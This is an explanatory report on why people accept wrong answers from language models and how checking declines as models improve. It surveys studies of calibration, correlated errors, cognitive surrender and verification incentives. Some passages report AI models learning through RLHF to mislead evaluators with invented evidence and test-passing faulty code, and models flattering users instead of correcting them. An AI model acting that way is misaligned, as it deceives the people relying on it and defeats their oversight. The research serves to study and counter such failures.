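The same study also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, which matters more to an analyst deciding what to check. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

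In the multiple-choice tests, participants then answered the questions themselves and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, slightly less often than the model, which was right 39% of the time.

The participants had no special expertise. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. People would overestimate a more accurate model by less, but they could not tell from its higher average accuracy alone which answers were wrong.

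Wording that matched the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps, but even that confidence is an imprecise guide to whether an individual answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model with well-calibrated confidence that is wrong 25% of the time. If it withheld enough doubtful answers to cut its error rate to 5%, it would also withhold more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, the user would receive about 37 right ones and 2 wrong ones.

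Training on people's ratings could make wrong answers harder to spot, because a rater can only reward an answer for seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. They trained the models to score well on an automatic substitute for human approval. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers:

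| Task and approval signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, signal built from judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, signal built from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, signal based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work. But its invented evidence was more convincing, and faulty programs now often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

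However, the experiment had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the start of each passage during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was not given the passage, so it could reward only plausibility. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the test with human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing people would find the remaining errors.

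The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about how well readers detect mistakes. When a model had learned to sound plausible on questions it could not answer, people with the source in front of them accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers.

### Questioning the model and searching for evidence

With more time, a reader can question the model or look for evidence herself. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested both approaches on hard questions with two possible answers, covering law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language.

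In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a language model, spending about seven minutes on each question. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants guessed first, questioned the model however they liked, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

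Questioning exposed some errors. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer this time. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies. This method would fail with a model that gave the same wrong account every time.

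Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. Challenging a model directly may be less productive. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants pushed back on a model's mistakes and received flattery and other persuasion instead of corrections.

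In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read the model's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without AI. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Later participants earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right, but the effect persisted.

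Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. The bus paragraph could easily have the same effect. An analyst who confirms that the travel survey exists and that past fare cuts raised journeys by 3% may feel surer about the 5,000 jobs, even though neither fact supports that figure.

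The questions were also hard, and some of what people found online may have pointed to the wrong answer regardless of what they had read first. The experiment can't rule out this explanation. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the model's answers. They scored 73% on average, against 74% for freelancers who saw the model's answer, and two of the ten scored about 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. But this group was too small to settle the matter, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

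Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

### Asking again, or asking a second model

A reader can get a second opinion from a model in seconds, but asking the same model again adds little, as the majority votes in He's paper showed. A different model would be a much better check if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's.

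Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and that whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question. If their errors are correlated, they might both be wrong on six, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 81 | 86 |
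| One right, one wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| First model's errors that disagreement exposes | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

When two models agree, their answer is wrong less often than the 10% rate for either model alone, whether their errors are independent or correlated. But agreement helps far less when the errors are correlated, and the second model then fails to catch most of the first model's mistakes.

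Researchers have repeatedly found that different models' errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user without the answer key could not have known which model to believe.

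Policy papers also need estimates of numbers that nobody can look up, such as how many extra drivers a scheme would require. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on numerical estimates. In the main test, averaging did not shrink the models' persistent errors at all, because the models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, averaging would have shrunk them by a factor of nearly four. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. An office that averages several models' estimates may get a steadier number that is no more accurate.

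Some pairs of language models share far more mistakes than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. The rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs.

Choosing a second model from a different developer seems sensible because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more when models shared a developer or an underlying architecture. But errors also overlapped more between accurate models, so the two best models available may share many of their remaining mistakes. In the test of numerical estimates, models from the same family were no more alike than others.

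Agreement among a large number of models can be strong evidence. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 exam questions. At least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong on only seven questions, and for six of those the question or the answer key was at fault. But few offices will consult 37 models, and two models can confidently share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to science questions, and that each model repeated it in most runs. That comparison covered only 46 questions, and some of their answer keys may also have been faulty.

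Disagreement between models is often a more useful sign of error than one model's own uncertainty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was according to a second model. On a standard set of exam questions, this identified errors better than the first model's uncertainty in 12 of 15 pairs. It can expose mistakes that the first model makes with complete confidence, which asking that model again would not reveal.

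Using checkers that work in different ways also helps. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that checks reasoning one step at a time with two models that judge a solution as a whole. At least one of the three made a mistake on 15 problems, but all three made mistakes on only two of them.

Even a good second model finds some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the strongest second model found 58% of factual errors and 53% of inconsistencies. For errors that depended on the context of the work, the two best review arrangements found only 26% to 31%, and the others found 9% to 18%. A second model might well notice that the bus scheme would cost £42 million and not £24 million, but it is less likely to point out that unemployed people under 25 already travel at half price. False alarms were also common. When one of the reviewers checked computer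 code, only 36% of its objections were correct, and someone would have had to look into the rest.

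## Why people accept wrong answers

Many wrong answers reach the final draft because the reader has no practical way to detect them. But people also accept answers that a minute's thought would have shown to be wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or believe the system's judgement is better than their own.

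Ordinary work is a poor place to study why people accept wrong answers, because accepting a model's answer is usually the right decision. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they control whether the model is right, so they can compare people who receive good or bad advice with people who receive none.

### Puzzles with an assistant that was often wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants made a total of 9,593 attempts at single questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In these questions, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

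Participants with access to AI saw a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, each with a short explanation. Participants could consult or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Another 238 people could consult it, and did so on a little over half of the questions. They scored 71.0% when the assistant was set to be right, 25 points higher than the group without it, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, 14 points lower (the paper's abstract gives 15). The people with the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77% versus 65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly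 less confident.

The press has reported that people accepted the assistant's wrong answers either 80% or 73% of the time, and both figures come from the paper. In the first experiment, people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, including one in which payment and feedback made people more careful, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1% of the time.

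Both figures are shares of the wrong answers people received, and people often didn't consult the assistant. In the first experiment, they consulted it on 52.8% of the questions on which it was set to be wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those questions.

The acceptance rates also include people who would have given the same answer alone, which is the weakness that Ibrahim and colleagues noted. People without the assistant got more than half of the questions wrong, so the 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

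Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias because they see it as a general dependence on the system's judgement, not just a tendency to make particular errors.

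However, the term describes a mental process, while the experiments mainly recorded answers. Participants would count as having surrendered even if they had read the assistant's explanation, thought it over and found it convincing. The results are good evidence that people accept wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they have stopped thinking.

The same results also show why it can be sensible to rely on an assistant. If *p* is the share of questions on which the assistant is right, and people use it as they did in the first experiment, then

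share of questions answered correctly = 0.71*p* + 0.315(1 − *p*).

People scored 45.8% alone. They would score the same with an assistant that was right only 36% of the time, about 51% with one that was right half the time, and about 67% with one that was right 90% of the time. The last figure is probably too low, because people would have reason to consult a more accurate assistant more often.

Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the system reasons better than the user. But as in the flight simulator, people can score better overall and still make mistakes they would not have made alone.

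### Time pressure, payment and trust

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. The third, with 450 participants, paid some of them 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every question whether they had been right. The table shows how often people followed the assistant's advice once they had asked for it:

| Experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
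|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit barely changed how often people followed wrong advice, but it left them little chance to correct the errors. In the combined analysis of all the experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases.

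Time pressure also made good advice more valuable. Without the assistant, people scored 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with 30 seconds. Under the time limit, people who used the assistant at least twice scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. An official with an hour left before a deadline has good reason to consult a model but is also badly placed to notice its mistakes.

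With payment and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without them, and followed slightly more of the right ones. But bad advice still lowered their accuracy, from 64.2% on a question they answered without the assistant to 45.5% on questions where it was set to be wrong. This 19-point drop was larger than the 12-point drop in the group that received neither payment nor feedback, because payment and feedback helped people even more when they worked alone.

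How often participants accepted wrong answers also depended on their reasoning ability and their trust in AI. Suppose a typical participant accepts three wrong answers for every one she corrects. Based on the combined results, someone who trusted AI more than about five in six participants did would accept about 13 for every one corrected. Someone who did better on a short reasoning test than five in six participants would accept about one for every one corrected.

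These are correlations, and participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had just used the assistant. In the second experiment, reasoning ability did not predict how often people followed the advice they had asked for, so an office could not rely on hiring people who reason well to solve the problem.

The experiments also differ greatly from policy work. Shaw and Nave's paper, a preprint posted in January 2026, tests only one kind of puzzle. Each puzzle has a single right answer that a careful person can work out in a minute or two, so it is easier to check than most claims in a briefing. But the assistant was wrong far more often than a good current model would be, and its wrong answers were always the ones people found most tempting. These differences have opposing effects, so the acceptance rates can't be applied to a ministry.

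### Giving up "I don't know"

Unlike the puzzles, which always had an answer, policy questions sometimes can't be answered from the evidence, and an analyst should then write that nobody knows. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit that they don't know when a model offers them an answer.

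Researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong, so that sensible delegation to a reliable tool could not explain the results.

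The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three changes are real, but they come from different groups of people. The drop in "I don't know" answers comes from one experiment without payment, while the accuracy figures combine the unpaid groups from several experiments. The researchers measured confidence in only one experiment, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

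The direction was the same every time. In the other experiment that did not involve payment, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 36% to 6%. The remaining three experiments compared people with and without payment:

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
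| Second, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right. Some of them must therefore have given a wrong answer from the model to a question they would otherwise have answered correctly.

In the fourth experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, which made little difference to the results. Search engines and office software increasingly show AI answers this way, so an analyst may see a model's suggestion before deciding whether to ask for one.

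Payment had a small effect. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI answered 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and got the remaining 76% wrong. These rates imply an average loss of 6 cents per question. Without AI, the average loss was about half a cent.

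The loss with AI is 36 cents over six questions, nearly as much as the 30 pence participants received for taking part. These sums are tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards or a threat to someone's reputation might have a stronger effect. In the third experiment, payment also led people to ask the model for fewer answers, an average of 4.53 out of six instead of 5.27. The researchers conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability to use it.

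The participants may not have been unreasonable. They had no feedback and no warning that the model would fail, and many had probably received good answers from chatbots before. A person who has mostly had right answers is justified in feeling confident about the next one. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the model is usually right. If they do, much of the change would be an improvement, because people would correctly answer questions they used to leave blank.

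Current models also do better on this material. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often answered the others correctly. The experiments measure how readily people accept an answer when one is available, so they can't be used to estimate how often today's assistants mislead people.

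People's readiness to accept a model's answer matters most for questions that go beyond the evidence. Suppose a ministry wants to know how many extra jobs would result from abolishing bus fares for young people, but no country has done this in similar circumstances. An analyst working alone might write that no reliable estimate exists. If a model has already given her a figure of 5,000, she may find that harder to write.

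### Learning from mistakes

Shaw and Nave gave the same participants both payment and feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two made people more careful. Payment alone did little in the film experiments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately and found a large effect.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation showed how much participants had come to rely on the assistant.

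When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, participants showed no sign of having learned how reliable the assistant was after four conversations. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

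People relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. In another experiment, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. Flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success.

The questions were hard enough that people were unlikely to notice a mistake on their own. In a preliminary test, students got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing. An analyst would do better in her own field, but in an unfamiliar one she would be in much the same position as the students.

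Users also learn from feedback unusually fast when the assistant is always wrong. If it were right nine times in ten, a user who learned the correct answer to five questions would have a 59% chance of seeing no mistakes. For many policy questions, such as the effect of free buses on youth employment, feedback takes years.

### What overreliance looks like on a screen

These experiments measure overreliance from people's final answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people used the mouse and keyboard.

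Researchers recruited 77 people from two universities to do three tasks with GPT-4's help. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model to make plausible mistakes and to defend them if challenged. They planted 11 errors in the summary and 20 in the travel advice. In one of the summary errors, the model wrote that sneezing flushes out "cells", where the article had "particulates".

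For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the survival task, they measured how much worse people's rankings were with the model than without it. They then divided the record of clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and pasted text into short segments, grouped similar segments with a program, and looked for groups in which overreliance was especially high or low.

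In the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. People with low overreliance pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. In the survival task, people with high overreliance went back to the model's answer for each item they ranked, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read the answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

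People with low overreliance also tended to spend time reading the task before using the model. Several said they already had a rough idea of what they wanted to write by then. This gave them something to compare the model's answer with, as the medical students had when they revised their own notes with an AI draft.

In a fifth pattern, people doubted an answer and asked the model that gave it to resolve the doubt. Nine participants with high overreliance paused for a long time in the survival task and then typed a follow-up question to the model. One asked "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to the model's claim that matches would be crucial there. But the model had instructions to defend its ranking, and some participants reported that its replies changed their minds.

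Liu and colleagues call these patterns correlations. A person may paste whole paragraphs because she is short of time or doesn't care about the task. The researchers also told participants to use the model and made the tasks hard enough that participants would need its help to finish in 15 minutes. The patterns come from a small part of the data. The program found 154 groups of similar segments, of which 54 passed the reliability checks and only 18 had clearly high or low overreliance.

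Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data to predict whether a particular person is relying too much on a model. A manager who judged her staff by how often they pasted text would penalise some who had checked it carefully first. Liu and colleagues propose changes to chat software that would respond to signs of overreliance, but they did not test these changes.

### Evidence from professionals

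Most participants in these experiments were students or people doing paid online tasks. Policy staff have more expertise, a reputation to protect, and colleagues who will read their work, which might make them more careful. But they also have deadlines, and Liu and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes work some people may defer to a model to avoid blame for mistakes. Expertise protected people only partly in the mammogram experiment, where wrong suggestions greatly reduced the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists.

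An influential 2023 experiment, summarised in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), tested management consultants with the language models of that time. When consultants developed ideas for new products, those with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. But AI made their performance significantly worse on a business problem that required combining figures with customer interviews. This second task resembles policy analysis more closely, because consultants had to make a recommendation based on several kinds of evidence. Current models are much more capable, so the exact size of these effects is now mainly of historical interest.

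Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a similar trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, where they work. It involved 143 staff, about 7% of the bank's workforce. Each person chose either a document task or a data task, and the researchers then randomly chose who could use a tool based on GPT-4o.

In the document task, staff answered questions about insurance companies' financial reports. Those with AI scored 17% higher and took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Staff who had done badly on an earlier test without AI gained the most. The tool worked well when the answer was in one section of the report, but less well when staff had to combine information from throughout the document, as policy work often requires.

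In the data task, staff analysed a large insurance dataset, and those with AI scored 12% lower. That percentage understates the increase in mistakes because both groups did well. The group without AI averaged 36.5 out of 40 and the group with AI 32.3, so the marks lost more than doubled, from 3.5 to 7.7. The AI group didn't save a significant amount of time either.

The trial can't show that overreliance caused these mistakes. The researchers compared people with and without the tool and did not plant wrong answers, so nobody knows how many errors came from the model and how many of those the staff accepted. Some of the difference may also come from the spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables that the other group used. But the bank's staff worked with real financial documents and data, so the trial is much closer to government analysis than film trivia is.

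*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how people with professional training respond to wrong advice. It compared participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks with AI recommendations. When the recommendation was wrong on an easy task, the West Point participants had about 60% lower odds of following it than the public did. Training may help, but people who attend a military academy also differ from the public in other ways. An easy identification task is also much simpler to check than a policy paper.

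None of these studies measured how often civil servants, policy analysts or economists accepted advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. The trial at the Central Bank of Ireland comes closest, but it measured only the quality of the finished work. Any estimate for policy staff would therefore be an extrapolation from students, online participants and professionals in other fields. The evidence is strong enough to expect that policy staff would accept some wrong answers they could have caught, but too indirect to estimate how often.

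## Why checking declines as models improve

An attentive analyst who doesn't overtrust the model may still stop checking its output. Each check takes time, and the better the model is, the less often she finds an error. At some point she can reasonably decide that checking isn't worth her time. Under some conditions, the finished work will then contain more errors than it did with a worse model.

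### When a check pays

Suppose a model has drafted a document and the analyst must decide whether to check it. Let *e* be the chance that the document contains a serious error, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *c* the cost of the check to her, and *L* her own loss if the error survives, such as a missed promotion. If she doesn't check, she expects to lose *eL*. If she does, she pays *c* and still expects to lose *e*(1 − *d*)*L*, because checks sometimes fail. Checking therefore pays only if

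*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

and she stops when the error rate falls below

*e\** = *c* / (*dL*).

The following numbers are invented for illustration. If a check costs her £200 and finds 80% of errors, and a surviving error costs her £10,000, the threshold is 200 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 2.5%. Suppose also that each surviving error costs the public £1,000,000. The table compares two models, one on each side of the threshold:

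| | Model wrong in 3% of documents | Model wrong in 2% of documents |
|---|---|---|
| What a check saves the analyst, on average | £240 | £160 |
| Documents she checks | All | None |
| Documents that keep an error | 0.6% | 2% |
| Analyst's expected cost per document | £260 | £200 |
| Expected public loss per document | £6,000 | £20,000 |

More than three times as many errors remain with the better model, yet the analyst is £60 better off per document. Her manager would probably be pleased too, because she finishes sooner.

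The problem arises because an error costs her much less than it costs the public. With the 2% model, a £200 check would prevent £16,000 of expected public loss but save her only £160. If she bore the public's whole loss, she would keep checking until the error rate fell to 0.025%, or one document in 4,000. At error rates between 0.025% and 2.5%, she skips checks that would save the public more than they cost.

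Even without checking, a model with errors in fewer than 0.6% of its documents would leave fewer errors than the 3% model did after checking. In this example, the harm comes from models that are accurate enough that people check them less, but still make too many errors to be used unchecked.

### Published models of the same choice

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with more complex mathematics. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who chooses between accepting an AI's advice and solving the problem herself. Because solving it takes effort, she may rationally accept the advice even when she is more accurate than the AI.

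*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much of a task to delegate to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. She decides based on her own costs and rewards, but her institution has more at stake. No one in the model is biased or mistaken about the AI, yet a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can cause a large change in behaviour, such as delegating a task instead of doing it by hand. AI makes workers who are good at spotting errors more valuable to the institution, but it can make others less valuable than they were without it.

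AI may also change who takes on the work. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review and finds that once AI is capable enough, less conscientious reviewers, who would previously have declined, agree to review and let the AI do the job. The pool of reviewers grows, but their average effort falls. Consultancies could similarly accept government contracts that they once lacked the staff to fulfil and let AI do the work.

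The reversal in the worked example depends on the analyst making either a full check or none, and that assumption may not hold. Huang and colleagues mention a common formula in which each extra unit of effort finds the same share of the remaining errors. Suppose she can check in steps that cost £60 each and find half of the remaining errors. With £10,000 at stake, another step pays for itself as long as more than 1.2% of documents still contain an error. She takes two steps with a model that makes errors in 4% of documents and one step with a model that makes errors in 2%, and in both cases 1% of documents still contain an error. The better model saves her £60 a document and leaves the public no better or worse off.

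Real checking is a mixture of both. An analyst can choose how many citations to look up, but she either consults a transport economist or doesn't. Better models may also leave a larger share of errors that take an economist to find, if developers find it easier to eliminate invented studies than unsuitable assumptions. Checking would then take more effort and find fewer errors, so she would stop while the error rate was still above 2.5%.

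The example also assumes that she knows the model's error rate, cares only about the consequences for herself, and never introduces an error when checking a correct document. Professional pride or a low opinion of the model would keep many analysts checking even when the error rate is below the threshold. If she believed that the 2% model was wrong 3% of the time, she would keep checking, and only 0.4% of documents would still contain an error.

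### Raising the stakes, and planting errors

An office can try to restore checking by making errors more costly to the analyst, but the loss she must face grows as the model improves. She needs more than £12,500 at stake to check a model that is wrong 2% of the time, more than £50,000 at 0.5%, and more than £250,000 at 0.1%. Making checks cheaper also helps, without raising the stakes, but checks have to keep getting cheaper as errors get rarer. A check is worthwhile if it costs less than £160 at an error rate of 2%, or less than £40 at 0.5%.

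Rewards for accuracy have the same weakness. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the "human-AI contracting paradox", their term for an organisation having to pay people more to stay alert for an AI's mistakes as the AI becomes more reliable. The organisation may then rationally delay adopting the AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

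Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether a person's work is right, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. With a fixed reward for each right answer, it grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. Bonuses for overall accuracy have the same problem, as do random spot checks. An auditor who inspects one document in ten will usually find it correct whether or not the analyst checked it, so the analyst usually gets the reward either way.

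The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. Heavy penalties for errors that survive checking would cost an office much less, because it would rarely impose them. But the penalty would have to grow as errors became rarer, and an analyst can't lose much more than her job and savings, though a whole firm could be liable for far more.

Audits could work better if auditors looked for evidence that the analyst had checked the model's output. If skipping a check carried a 5% chance of a £5,000 penalty, she would expect to lose £250 by skipping it, however accurate the model was. The evidence could be notes on the sources she opened, but she might learn to produce the notes without checking.

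Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer makes the AI's output wrong in a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to people who correct it. Suppose the office in the example planted errors in 3% of documents and attached the same £10,000 stake to each error. A check would then save the analyst at least £240 on average, even if the model made no mistakes of its own. The planted errors have to look natural, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. They designed the scheme for repetitive work such as data labelling. In a ministry, somebody would also have to remove every planted error before the minister read the briefing.

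Another option is to make a model's mistakes easier to predict. Wharton recommends AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Suppose a fifth of the documents cover one subject, and a model makes errors in 9% of those and 0.25% of the rest. Its average error rate is 2%, the same as that of the model that nobody checked. But an analyst who knows this pattern will check the documents on the weak subject, leaving errors in only 0.56% of all documents.

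### Recruiters with better and worse advice

The theory predicts that people put in less effort when their assistant is better. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. The experiment used prediction algorithms, not language models, and is now mainly of historical interest, but unusually, it varied the quality of the advice.

Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and chose candidates with strong mathematical skills. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always. Recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. These are his estimates for the last 32 applications,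 after a practice period:

| Advice | Followed it | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Practically always right | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% algorithm followed its advice more often than those with the 75% algorithm. They also spent about 11 seconds less on each application, a statistically clear difference. However, recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent about as long as those who had no advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mediocre advice makes people work harder than it is evidence that good advice makes them stop working.

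Dell'Acqua also concludes that the better algorithm led to worse decisions, but the evidence is weak. The one-point difference in right decisions could easily be due to chance. A measure that took recruiters' confidence into account favoured the weaker algorithm by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that even this result would replicate. He also notes that recruiters read different descriptions of the two algorithms. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have influenced recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did.

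Collins mainly objects that the 85%-accurate algorithm would have done much better alone. A recruiter who accepted all its advice without reading any applications would have been wrong about 15% of the time, yet the recruiters who used it were wrong about 26% of the time. Too little checking can't explain this difference. The recruiters must have rejected good advice more often than they corrected bad advice, which the worked example assumes never happens. Where people are much less accurate than the model, making them check more may lead to worse decisions.

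### Rare errors are harder to notice

Even people who keep checking may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists have studied this in people who search images for rare targets, such as tumours or weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage inspection in which the share of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that no target is there.

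*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff. But it may not occur in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

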